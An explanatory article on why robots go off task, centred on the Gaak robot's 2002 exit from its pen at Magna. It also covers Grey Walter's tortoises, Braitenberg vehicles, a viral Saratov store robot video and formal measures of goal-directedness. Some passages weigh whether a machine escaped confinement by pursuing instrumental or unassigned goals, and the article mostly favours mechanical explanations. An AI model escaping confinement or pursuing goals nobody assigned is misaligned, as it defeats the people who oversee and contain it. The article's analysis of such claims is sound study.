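# Off-task robot behaviour: emergent goals or gaps in the specification

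## A robot that left its pen, and the terms needed to explain it

Off-task behaviour is anything a robot does that is not part of its assigned task, whatever the cause. A cleaning robot that drives out of the front door is off task, and so is a factory arm that keeps moving after a stop signal. Observers tend to explain such behaviour by saying either that the robot has acquired a goal of its own or that it is following rules that did not cover the situation it met. Both can produce the same behaviour, so choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the robot's program works as well as a record of what the robot did.

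In one of the better-known cases, a wheeled robot called Gaak, about two feet tall, left its enclosure at the Magna science centre in Rotherham, South Yorkshire, in June 2002.

### What happened at Magna

Gaak belonged to "Living Robots", an experiment in which robots competed for energy before a paying audience. On 19 June it was out of the arena, in a small makeshift paddock. According to a newspaper report the next day, *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002), project leader Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield turned his back on the robot and returned 15 minutes later to find it gone. It had travelled down an access slope and through the centre's front door. A visitor, Dan Lowthorpe, nearly ran it over at the main entrance to the car park.

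Sharkey told the paper that since March the robots had "all learnt a significant amount" and were "becoming more intelligent by the day". He said it had "surprised us all" that Gaak could navigate out of the building and as far as the gates, and added that the robots were harmless. He gave no cause for the exit and did not claim that Gaak had wanted to leave. The setting probably influenced his choice of words, since he said in cs4fn's *Robot Wars*, an interview about his television and museum work, that research in a museum has to be "entertaining and dramatic as well". In the same interview he denied there was any evidence that a machine had ever felt or seen anything, so he is more likely to have used "intelligent" to mean "performs better" than "has wishes".

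A later account differs from Higgens's on how the robot got out and how far it went. In *Escape of the Gaak*, a 2016 University of Oxford blog post about the ethics of autonomous weapons, the robot moved along a barrier, went through a gap and crossed the car park to the M1 motorway. In Higgens's account, it forced its way out of the paddock and got no further than the car park entrance.

Higgens is the better source on where Gaak stopped. He wrote a day after the event and quotes the driver, who said he nearly ran the robot over "on my way in", which fits a car park but not a motorway. The Oxford post names no source for its version. How Gaak got out is harder to settle. Sharkey had his back turned, and neither account mentions any other witness, so "forced its way out" looks like an inference from an empty paddock, and the journey along the barrier may be one too. The two versions may be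 compatible, since a robot could push a light panel aside and leave through the gap.

### How a robot controller works

A mobile robot runs a sense-act loop, in which it reads its sensors, computes a movement, sends the movement to its motors and starts again, usually many times a second. A cleaning robot completes one pass through the loop when it detects a chair leg, turns a little, and checks its sensors again before moving on.

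The controller is the program in that loop that turns sensor readings into movements. When the cleaning robot's bumper is pressed, for example, the controller makes the robot reverse and then turn. Engineers can write a controller by hand or have a computer produce one through training, and the resulting robots may behave alike.

A policy is a controller that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, usually written π(a | s). When the cleaning robot's bumper is pressed, its policy might give 0.5 to turning left, 0.5 to turning right and 0 to driving forward. The robot has access only to its sensor readings, so its policy gives the same probabilities in any two situations that produce the same readings (and, if the robot has a memory, the same history). For example, a robot that senses only nearby walls gets the same readings in an open doorway as in the middle of an empty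 floor.

The simplest controllers consist of reactive rules, which link a sensor reading directly to a movement, such as "if the left sensor detects a wall, turn right". These rules involve no plan and no represented aim. A planner uses a model of the surroundings to predict where various sequences of movements would lead, then picks one that reaches a stated target. For example, a delivery robot uses a planner when it searches its map for the shortest route to a ward, and searches again when it meets a locked door. If a robot with a planner leaves a building, an engineer can look up its target and route. A robot with only reactive rules can leave the same building without any internal representation of the outside.

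Training produces a policy from examples or scores instead of written rules. In training by reward, the designers supply a number r after each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a walking robot can gradually learn to stop falling over if it earns a point for every centimetre of forward travel. In training by demonstration, people perform the task and the algorithm adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the movements they made. A robot arm can learn to fold towels from recordings of a person steering it through the motions.

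Artificial evolution, the method used at Magna, is related to training by reward. It scores a whole run instead of single steps, copies the controllers with the best scores, mixes or slightly alters the copies, and repeats. All of these methods shape a policy only through the situations that came up in training. This limit matters when a robot leaves its pen, because the policy's behaviour in any other situation is whatever the trained numbers happen to produce.

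### What the robots learned, and what their designers fixed

The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it*, written as the robots first went into the arena, describes five large predators and six smaller prey, though Higgens counted 12 robots. The prey recharged through solar panels under bright lights, while the predators had to catch prey and drain their batteries. From time to time, the team planned to pick the two robots with the most energy, program half of each one's "genes" into another robot, and let that robot replace the weakest. The genes governed where, when and how fast a robot moved. The team planned to continue this process for two years.

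An unsigned magazine article, *hard wired for survival*, adds that neural networks controlled the robots. In a robot, these are sets of weighted connections from sensors to motors. The article also says that every robot was assigned the same goal, to obtain energy, and it lists Gaak among the predators, as the Oxford post does.

So the designers fixed the bodies, the sensors, the sources of energy and the score, and selection changed the genes. How much room that left for new behaviour depends on the size of the networks, which none of these accounts gives. In a different experiment with evolved robots, described in Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, each network had 11 neurons attached to sensors and 3 that controlled two tracks and a blue light. Every sensor neuron was connected to every output neuron, which made 33 connections, and eight bits set the strength of each, for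 a genome of 264 bits. Evolution changed only these strengths, while the wiring stayed fixed. The robots still evolved ways of concealing from one another where food was, although no programmer had written a rule for concealment. A very small reactive network can therefore produce behaviour that nobody programmed, so the novelty of a behaviour is, on its own, poor evidence of a goal.

Sharkey's word "learnt" could refer to change over generations or to change within one robot's lifetime. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, who also evolved predators and prey, distinguish these in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, where ontogenetic change means change in a robot's controller during its own lifetime. Press reports on Magna do not clearly separate the two. The Independent describes breeding, while The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars for real* (2002), a summary of a BBC report,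 gives the aim as finding out whether the robots could learn from their experiences. Gaak could have worked out how to leave during its 15 minutes in the paddock if its connection strengths changed while it ran. If only breeding changed the genes, its controller was the same at the end of that time as at the start, and it cannot have worked out there how to leave.

Selection for "escape" does not settle why Gaak left its pen either. The Independent predicted that the robots would develop "fairly sophisticated escape routines", but this meant prey fleeing predators inside the arena. Gaak was a predator, and its ancestors survived by catching prey.

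### Four explanations of an exit

The simplest candidate explanation is that Gaak followed a rule that did not cover the gap. Suppose its network produced roughly "keep moving, and turn away from obstacles". In a closed arena that rule keeps a robot inside, and selection would never have tested it against an opening. In a paddock with a loose panel, the same behaviour takes the robot out sooner or later, depending on its speed, the pen and the gap. Household robots can get out in the same way. A cleaning robot in Malta left home while its owners were away camping. Its owner told Lovin Malta, in *Naxxar Woman Breaks Down Exactly How A Robot Escaped Her Home*, that a faulty automatic garage door had opened by itself and the robot had begun its scheduled 6 a.m. round. She also said that it "found the occasion to head out", but the schedule and the open door are enough to explain the trip. An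 open gate is also part of the story of Promobot, a Russian robot that reached a public road in 2016, as Perlongo (2016) retold it in *Russian ‘runaway robot’ causes traffic jam*.

A hardware or sensor fault would explain the escape without any error in the controller. If a dead sensor keeps returning "nothing ahead", a robot with a sound avoidance rule will drive straight into a fence, and a makeshift fence may give way. A motor stuck on forward would have the same effect. Outside forces are another cause that doesn't involve the controller. A gust later carried off a robotic balloon from the same centre while two technicians were moving it. The balloon could steer round obstacles, and the news report, reposted as *The robots are loose!... Well, one, anyway*, used the headline "Robot balloon escapes".

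Gaak might also have left in pursuit of a subgoal derived from its assigned goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls these instrumental goals. UST Media, reporting his views, defines them as sub-goals that an AI system sets itself to help achieve its main goal. Gaak's main goal was to get energy, and a predator could get energy only from prey, so a predator alone in a paddock would have had reason to leave. On the day the story broke, a reader made a similar guess in the Slashdot discussion under jerkychew's *"Living robot" Escapes Lab, Makes It To...Parking Lot* (2002), that the robot might have "figured" there was prey in the car park.

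Getting out could only have been a subgoal if something in the controller connected it with getting energy, as a planner would. No account of Gaak describes a planner or any memory of where the prey were. A reactive rule could have produced the same route. According to *hard wired for survival*, the robots recognised one another by the heat they gave off. A network that turns towards a warm robot may well turn towards a warm person or a car engine, but it is unknown whether there was any such heat source between the paddock and the car park.

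The last explanation is that Gaak had a goal nobody assigned, such as being outside or avoiding confinement. Another commenter in the Slashdot thread was sure that Gaak "had the desire to break out of the cage". The University of Oxford post does not claim this about Gaak, but it uses the case to warn that learning machines are unpredictable and that a machine able to change its sub-goals may one day change its goals. But unpredictability is common to all four explanations, and even a broken sensor is unpredictable. A goal in the strict sense is an outcome that a system steers towards by changing its actions when circumstances change. To show such a goal, Gaak would have had to find another way out with the gap closed, or leave other pens as well, and a single exit shows neither. It is also hard to see how selection could have favoured a drive to be outdoors, since it rewarded stored energy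 and there was no prey outdoors to drain. Such a drive could still have arisen as a by-product of something useful in the arena, so this explanation is possible, but it is the least supported of the four.

### Why the cause matters for the repair

Closing the gap would have kept Gaak in that paddock under almost any of these explanations, so a successful patch is little evidence of the cause. The lasting repair depends on which explanation is right. If the robot lacked a rule about boundaries, the designers need to add one or train it in pens that have openings. If a part was faulty, they need to replace it and add a check that stops the robot when its readings make no sense; retraining the controller would not help. If the robot left to serve its assigned goal, they need to write the boundary into the objective, because a capable robot has reason to look for another way out as long as the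 objective counts energy but not staying inside. If the robot was pursuing a goal that nobody assigned, even that may fail, because the written objective could already be correct. The designers would then have to change the training itself or discard the controller.

Engineers may throw away a sound controller if they attribute the robot's exit to a goal when the only cause was a loose panel. If the robot did have a goal and they blame the panel, they will keep repairing the pen indefinitely, and a stronger robot may do damage between repairs.

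### What is missing on Gaak

The published accounts do not settle the question. They only slightly favour the simpler explanations, because none describes a controller able to represent an aim. They include no log of sensor readings or motor commands, no record of the network's connection strengths on the day, and no count of the generations bred since March. They also do not describe the state of the barrier after the robot left, which would have shown whether the robot pushed it or found it open. The Independent had reported that the robots would be monitored round the clock, but no account mentions a recording of the paddock.

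Sparse records like these are common in robotics. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) found accident statistics surprisingly hard to obtain, although more than 2.4 million industrial robots were in use. It cites a Finnish study in which most of the accidents happened when a robot moved unexpectedly "from worker's point of view". That phrase describes what the worker expected but doesn't explain why the robot moved, and "surprised us all" leaves the same gap for Gaak. No account mentions anyone trying the simplest check, which would have been to put Gaak back in the paddock, once with the barrier as it was and once with it properly fastened, and watch.

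## How simple movement and avoidance rules come to look purposeful

A robot can look purposeful with very little machinery. In the late 1940s W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built two wheeled robots, each with two sensors, two motors and two amplifying valves. Newspapers soon described them as toys that fed themselves and went to sleep when tired. Walter wanted to know whether the connections between just a few parts could produce complex behaviour. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, Holland used Walter's unpublished notes and photographs to work out how the machines produced their behaviour, and how much of it their admirers had read into them.

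### Grey Walter's tortoises

Walter called the robots tortoises and named the first two Elmer and Elsie. A light sensor sat on the steering column, so it always faced the same way as the front wheel. The shell hung loosely and closed a switch when pushed out of place. Walter's notes describe four patterns of behaviour.

In the dark, the steering motor turned the front wheel continuously while the drive motor ran at half speed, and the tortoise moved across the floor in loops. A moderate light tripped a relay that stopped the steering and ran the drive motor at full speed. The wheel stayed at whatever angle it had reached, so the tortoise usually set off a little to one side of the light, lost it, scanned again and set off on a better line. A very bright light restarted the steering at half speed, and the tortoise swerved away. Pressure on the shell fed the amplifier's output back into its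 input, which made the circuit oscillate about once a second and stop responding to light. The tortoise then butted, turned and recoiled until the shell swung free.

This fourth pattern is the closest to a robot getting out of a pen. In *The Design of M. Speculatrix*, Walter (1953) explains that he set the timing so that the tortoise spent about a third of each cycle steering hard and pushing gently, and the rest pushing hard and steering gently. This gave it a reasonable chance of "getting through a gap". Walter wanted the tortoise to get through gaps and built that aim into the circuit as a time constant, but nothing in the tortoise represented a gap.

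Some of the tortoises' behaviour served no purpose Walter had in mind. A tortoise on its way to a lamp would push light obstacles aside, and its wandering sometimes left them lined up against the wall. In his notes, Walter called this "tidy behaviour" and attributed it to the interaction of simple reflexes. Recharging looked even more like an animal meeting a need. As the battery ran down, the amplifiers lost power, so the bright lamp in the tortoise's hutch stopped repelling it and the tortoise drove in to the charger. Holland found no record that the full cycle ever worked. A 1950 BBC newsreel shows Elsie heading straight home to recharge, but he concludes that somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering to make her path straight.

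Holland also thinks the captions to Walter's time-exposure photographs may misread the tortoises' behaviour, even though Walter, who knew the circuit, wrote or at least approved them. In one photograph a tortoise approaches a lamp and then circles it at a distance. According to the caption, it is seeking the best level of light instead of the brightest, but Holland points out that a tortoise that kept losing the lamp and failing to reach it would leave the same track. Another caption describes a "dance" in front of a mirror as a sign of self-recognition. The circuit could produce a dance, because light from the reflected headlamp switched the headlamp off and darkness switched it on again. But in the photograph Elsie is carrying a candle far brighter than her headlamp, and her track looks to Holland more like repeated approaches to the candle's reflection and bumps against the glass.

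### Two Braitenberg vehicles

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg took the same idea further in his 1984 book *Vehicles*, which describes imaginary machines of increasing complexity. He deliberately gave their behaviour psychological names. Two of the simplest machines have a light sensor on each side at the front and a driven wheel on each side at the back. Each wheel turns faster when the sensor connected to it receives more light.

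Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the vehicle and to its left. The left sensor is nearer and reads 8, while the right sensor reads 6 (both numbers are invented). In the first vehicle, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, and each unit of light adds 1 cm per second to that wheel's speed, so the left wheel runs at 8 cm per second and the right wheel at 6. A two-wheeled vehicle turns towards its slower wheel, at a rate equal to the difference in wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. With wheels 20 cm apart, that is 2/20 = 0.1 radians per second, or about 6 degrees per second to the right. The vehicle veers away from the lamp and slows down as the light fades, which Braitenberg called fear.

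The second vehicle has the same parts with the wires crossed. The left sensor now drives the right wheel at 8 cm per second, and the right sensor drives the left wheel at 6. The vehicle turns left, towards the lamp, until both sensors read the same and the lamp is straight ahead. As it gets closer, both readings rise and it speeds up until it hits the lamp, a behaviour Braitenberg called aggression.

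The names describe these two runs well but don't reliably predict what the vehicles will do in others. If the lamp is exactly in front of the "fearful" vehicle, both sensors read the same, both wheels turn at the same speed, and the vehicle drives straight into it. If somebody switches the lamp off, the "aggressive" vehicle rolls to a stop instead of looking for its target. Both results follow directly from the wiring, but an observer relying on the psychological names would not expect them.

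### Layers, walls and open space

Engineers did little to build on the tortoises for decades. *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* attributes the delay to the primitive electronics of the time and dates the revival to the behaviour-based robotics of the late 1980s, which relied mostly on reactive rules. Rodney Brooks of MIT had described its best-known design in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986). His controller is a stack of layers that all run at once. The lowest layer moves the robot away from nearby objects and halts it before a collision. The next makes the robot wander by changing its heading every ten seconds or so. A third detects open space in the distance and steers the robot towards it. A higher layer can override signals inside a lower one, but the lower layer keeps running.

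Suppose somebody steps in front of such a robot. It backs away, wanders for a while, and then heads for the far end of the room. A spectator might say that it waited for the person to move and then resumed its journey. The sequence comes from different layers controlling the wheels as the sensor readings change, and no part of the program contains it.

Wall following can look even more deliberate. A typical rule keeps a wall at a fixed distance on the robot's right by steering left when the wall is too close and right when it is too far away. At an opening, the reading jumps to "too far", so the robot steers right, round the end of the wall and out of the pen. Anyone watching would think it had patrolled the perimeter and taken the first exit, although the rule only controls its distance from a wall. Walter's notes describe similar behaviour in the tortoises, which had no wall-following rule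 but edged along an obstacle until they reached an end they could get round.

Some avoidance rules steer a robot towards whichever direction gives the longest distance reading. In a closed pen, this keeps the robot away from the walls. If the pen has an opening with clear floor beyond it, the longest reading is often through the opening. In a pen 4 m square, the longest possible reading between walls is the diagonal, about 5.7 m, but a sensor with a range of 8 m can return 8 m through the opening. The robot then turns towards the opening from some distance away and drives through it, as if it had noticed a way out, although the programmer wrote the rule only to prevent collisions.

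### An invented pen with a gap

A robot can get out of a pen without even these rules. In an invented example, a robot drives straight until it meets a wall, turns in a random direction away from it, and drives on. The pen is 4 m square, so its walls total 16 m. One wall has an opening 0.7 m wide and the robot is 0.3 m wide, which leaves a gap of 0.4 m for the robot's centre. If contacts are spread evenly along the walls, each has a 2.5% chance (0.4/16) of being at the gap.

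At one contact every ten seconds, the robot makes 90 contacts in 15 minutes. The chance that it misses the gap every time is 0.975⁹⁰, or about 10%, so it has about a 90% chance of leaving within that time. Half of such robots would be out in under five minutes.

The result assumes that contacts fall evenly along the walls, that each is independent of the one before, and that they occur at a constant rate. It also assumes that the robot passes through whenever its centre meets the effective gap, although in practice a robot arriving at a sharp angle may catch the edge. In a pen this size a robot travels about 3 m between walls on average, so one contact every ten seconds means a speed of about 0.3 m per second if turning takes no time.

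The assumption of independence is the most likely to fail. A robot that meets a wall at 45 degrees and always turns exactly 90 degrees in the same direction will keep retracing the same rectangle. It leaves on the first lap if the gap is on that rectangle. Otherwise it stays in the pen until something disturbs its path, and an observer might conclude that it was content there.

A wall follower moving at the same speed takes at most about 19 seconds to reach a wall and 53 seconds to go all the way round, so it gets out within about 75 seconds. This assumes its sensors detect the opening and it has room to turn through it.

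| Robot in the invented pen | Chance of leaving within 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| Random turns, effective gap 0.4 m, one contact per 10 s | about 90% |
| Random turns, effective gap 0.2 m, one contact per 10 s | about 68% |
| Random turns, effective gap 0.4 m, one contact per 20 s | about 68% |
| Fixed 90-degree turns on a repeating rectangle | 100% if the gap is on the rectangle, otherwise 0% |
| Wall follower | close to 100%, within about 75 s |

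The calculation also shows that an empty pen is weak evidence of exit-seeking. Suppose an exit-seeking robot would always get out within 15 minutes. A robot turning at random would get out in that time 90% of the time, so an empty pen favours the exit-seeking explanation by a factor of only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Gaak's absence after 15 minutes would be equally weak evidence of a goal if its paddock were as easy to leave by chance.

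### Why observers see purpose anyway

People see purpose even in moving geometric shapes. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, two triangles and a disc move around, into and out of a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people, and many told a connected story with a bully and a pair of victims or lovers.

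Someone who writes that a triangle "chases" a disc may be using the shortest description of how the shapes move, without believing that the triangle has wishes. More recent work on robots reduces this problem by offering people both kinds of explanation. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi and colleagues showed 106 people sequences of photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid, in everyday scenes. Below each sequence was a slider between a mechanical explanation of what the robot was doing and one that mentioned wants or beliefs. The average was about 41 on a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), so participants leaned slightly towards the mechanical explanation, though they still chose mental explanations for some scenes.

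How the robot behaves can change these answers. In a 2022 study with 119 participants across three experiments, a team again led by Marchesi had people watch short videos beside iCub and fill in a similar questionnaire before and after. When iCub greeted people, made eye contact and reacted to the videos with sounds of sadness or awe, participants shifted towards mental explanations. When it beeped and made repetitive movements instead, they did not. The researchers had arranged the reactions in both conditions, so people's answers changed in response to staged behaviour. Ratings of photographs may still be a poor guide to what people think when a robot is moving towards them.

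Simple rules look purposeful partly because behaviour is hard to analyse, even for someone determined not to see a mind in it. Braitenberg called this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis". As Shalizi explains it in a review of Braitenberg's book, designing a mechanism that does something is easier than finding out how nature has managed to do it. The same applies to a robot whose wiring is hidden. A builder can cross two wires in a minute, but an observer who sees only the robot's path has to choose among all the circuits that could have produced it, and "it is angry" is a much shorter hypothesis than any of them.

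Calculating how a vehicle will move can be laborious even when its wiring is known. According to UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior*, Braitenberg introduced his vehicles in 32 pages, whereas a recent book co-written by the cognitive scientist Jeff Yoshimi takes 250 pages to work out the paths they can trace.

Walter had noticed a similar limit with just two elements, A and B, each producing a different behaviour. He counted seven ways the pair could work: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other. In a passage that Holland quotes, Walter argued that simple observation could identify the first four, but that identifying the last three required interfering with the system. It is much harder to work out by observation how a robot controller with dozens of connections operates.

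Psychological language can still be useful for prediction, whatever the mechanism. One can correctly predict most of what a robot tortoise does by saying that it "goes for the light". The tortoise really does keep correcting its course towards a lamp, but whether it therefore has a goal depends on how strictly one defines "goal". Fear and self-recognition are much larger claims, and the same movements do not support them.

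### A push in a Saratov shop

A video that went viral in early September 2026 shows how quickly people make such claims. It shows a humanoid robot at Volga Store, an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, which presented the robot to customers as a technical consultant called Syoma. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* describes a customer holding out his hand, getting no response and lightly pushing the robot. The robot then moved towards him, swinging its arms and kicking as he backed away. It seemed to turn on the employees who tried to stop it, until one grabbed it from behind. Nobody reported any injuries.

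Many viewers described a humanoid robot's movements after it was pushed as revenge. *Un robot umanoid era să ia la bătaie clienții unui magazin*, a Romanian news report, says the recording does not show that the robot interpreted the push as an attack. According to the report, the robot's programming, its sensor readings or an automatic response to contact could have produced the movements.

Balance recovery is one such response. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức explains that a humanoid uses motion and position sensors to estimate its tilt, then shifts its body, swings its arms or takes a step to bring its centre of gravity back over its feet. If a sensor is noisy or the software miscalculates the direction of the correction, the robot may keep moving or head towards something nearby. Cutting the power on contact could make the robot fall on someone, so it would not be a simple remedy.

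Balance control explains some of the footage better than the rest. A push from the front tips a robot backwards, so the natural recovery step is also backwards, away from the person who pushed. An overcorrection could bring it forward again. Balance control alone seems less able to explain why the robot kept moving after a retreating customer and then turned towards the staff. Kiến Thức also describes a short pause between the stagger and the advance, which is hard to reconcile with a reflex that has to act within a fraction of a second.

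Remote control or staging would explain the whole sequence, and there are reasons to suspect one or the other. Jin (2026), in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине*, notes that a woman behind the counter hardly reacted and that some viewers suspected the shop of seeking publicity. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 also mentions suspicions of staging in *俄罗斯一机器人遭顾客推搡，俄机器人飞踢顾客被质疑为摆拍* (2026). According to Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem*, the shop often uses Syoma in its advertising, including a comic series about the robot going on a date. The shop's post about the incident did little to dispel the suspicions, calling the cause a mystery and saying that Syoma was undergoing an "emotional restart".

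None of these reports establishes the cause or proves that the shop staged the scene. According to Kiến Thức, the robot's model and operator were not publicly known, so outsiders could not check which movements its software could produce. If somebody was steering Syoma by remote control, the purpose that viewers saw in the kicks was real but belonged to the operator.

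## When a machine counts as having a goal

A robot tortoise that keeps correcting its course towards a lamp steers towards an outcome, and so does a delivery robot that plans its route to a ward. Philosophers disagree about whether such steering is enough for a machine to have a goal. On one view, a machine has a goal if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had one. On a stricter view, the machine must have an internal state that represents the outcome and causes its movements. Researchers have since turned these views into formulas and tests, and the same robot can have a goal according to one test but not another.

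### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the looser view in *True believers* (1981). He distinguished several ways of predicting what a system will do. Somebody who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the system's material make-up, as people usually do to predict the path of a falling stone. Somebody who takes the design stance relies on what the system is for, and expects an alarm clock set to seven to ring at seven, whatever its parts are made of. In the intentional stance, one treats the system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them, as a chess player does when she expects a chess program to rescue its queen.

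Dennett contrasts two views of belief, which apply equally well to goals. A realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about a person that observers guess well or badly. An interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on who is judging. Dennett's own position draws on both. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, which predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires, but whether its predictions come true doesn't depend on that choice. In a passage reproduced on the Lancaster University web page *The intentional stance*, he compares an Earthling who predicts people this way with a Martian who charts their physical paths. The Earthling's success would seem marvellous to anyone without the intentional stance, because it relies on patterns that survive all sorts of physical disturbance.

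Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not help predict its motion. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that this account still has to explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. By contrast, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well just by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal about how it plays. A controller can therefore be purely reactive and still be easier to predict if we treat it as having a goal.

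### A thermostat, a wall follower and a route planner

The stricter view belongs to a tradition in the philosophy of action in which a reason is an internal state, such as a desire, that causes the action. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts this view with Dennett's intentional stance, under which a reason is only the best explanation that somebody could give.

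From the intentional stance, a thermostat set to 20°C switches the heating on because it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. This predicts the behaviour correctly, but the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" is just as short and makes the same prediction. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a way to choose between such explanations. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases, but saying that the animal wants food does. A thermostat has one mechanism that covers every case, so by this standard saying that it wants something adds nothing. The stricter view has trouble excluding thermostats, because the setting on the dial is an internal state that stands for a temperature and helps cause the switching. To exclude them, defenders of that view have to require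 something more, such as a model of how actions lead to outcomes.

A wall follower that steers to stay 20 cm from a wall on its right also has a stored target, but the target is a distance. If it leaves a free-standing pen with one opening, it will come back, because the pen's wall is a single bent strip. Keeping the strip on its right takes the robot round one end, along the whole outer face, round the other end and back into the pen. In the invented 4 m pen described earlier, it would be back inside after about a minute. An observer who knew about the 20 cm target could predict this return, but one who saw the robot leave and concluded that it wanted to be outside would not expect it.

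A route planner has a goal whether we define a goal as a stored target that helps cause behaviour or as a target that makes behaviour easier to predict. If an engineer changes the planner's stored target, the robot goes somewhere else. Predicting the robot's destination from the target is also much easier than following the search step by step.

Few learned controllers contain anything as easy to find as a stored target position. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) offers a formal way to look for something similar. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the system cannot see the full state of the world and must act on its beliefs about it. Under the paper's definition, a machine counts as an agent if its internal states can be consistently interpreted as such beliefs and its behaviour as a solution to the problem. But even a machine with no outputs can have a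 consistent interpretation in which its states influence the world, although these "actions" exist only in the interpretation. Someone who looks inside a machine therefore still has to interpret what they find.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried a cruder search. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so goals leave no common signature. The experiment is weak evidence for such a general claim, since a goal that cannot be detected in raw weights might still be detectable in a network's activity. They also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can steer towards an outcome without storing a description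 of it. If so, failing to find a represented goal in a robot would not show that the robot has no goal.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation that compares two descriptions of the same behaviour without examining the system's internals. A device description is a rule that turns inputs into actions. An agent description consists of a goal and the actions that a nearly rational system would take to pursue it. The method computes how probable the observed actions would be under each description.

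Let D be the probability of the actions if the system is a device, and A the probability if it is an agent. Many devices and many goals are possible, so each of these is a weighted average:

D = Σ (weight of device d) × P(actions | inputs, d)

A = Σ (weight of goal u) × P(actions | inputs, pursuit of u)

If agent and device start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions, inputs) = A / (A + D).

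The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead. That makes 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion different rule tables. An agent knew the map and had one of the four balloons as its goal. At each step it took a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the calculation averaged over all values of ε.

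Regular behaviour can support either description. Suppose the triangle meets a wall ten times in the same situation and always turns the same way. The probability of this is 1 in 286 under the device average, but about 1 in a million if each move is chosen at random from four. The agent description gains support when the moves keep shortening the path to one balloon, even if the triangle rarely meets the same situation twice.

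Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a lower score means a better fit, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Odds from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | over 100 billion to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
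| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 to 1 for a device |

Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that was not one of the four goals they tested. The result also depends on whether the agent description allows goals to change. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. An agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49 (lower is better). When the agent could change goals along the way, its description scored 30.30, much better than the device description.

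The probability that the triangle is an agent also depends on how likely that was assumed to be beforehand. If only one such triangle in a thousand were an agent, the straight path to the magenta balloon would raise the probability to about 49%. Since the experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, the scores apply only to the paths and can't be used to infer a mechanism that produced them.

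### Measuring goal-directedness against chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Given a candidate goal, written as a utility function U that assigns a value to each outcome, MEG measures how much better that goal predicts the system's choices than random guessing.

To predict the choices of an imperfect pursuer, they take every level of success that is possible in the task and find the most random policy that achieves it. Maximum randomness (entropy) keeps out any assumption beyond the goal and the level of success. In tasks where the system sees the full state, these policies differ only in a number β, which sets how strongly the system favours better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. Calling this policy π_β, the actual policy π and the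 number of available actions n, the measure is

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here the sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, sees which one holds cheese and steps towards one of them. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is then log 2, which gives a predicted probability of 80%, and the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting each direction with equal probability gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

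The measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, because β can be negative. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no more likely to be accidental than consistent success, though they describe how to add a minus sign for avoidance.

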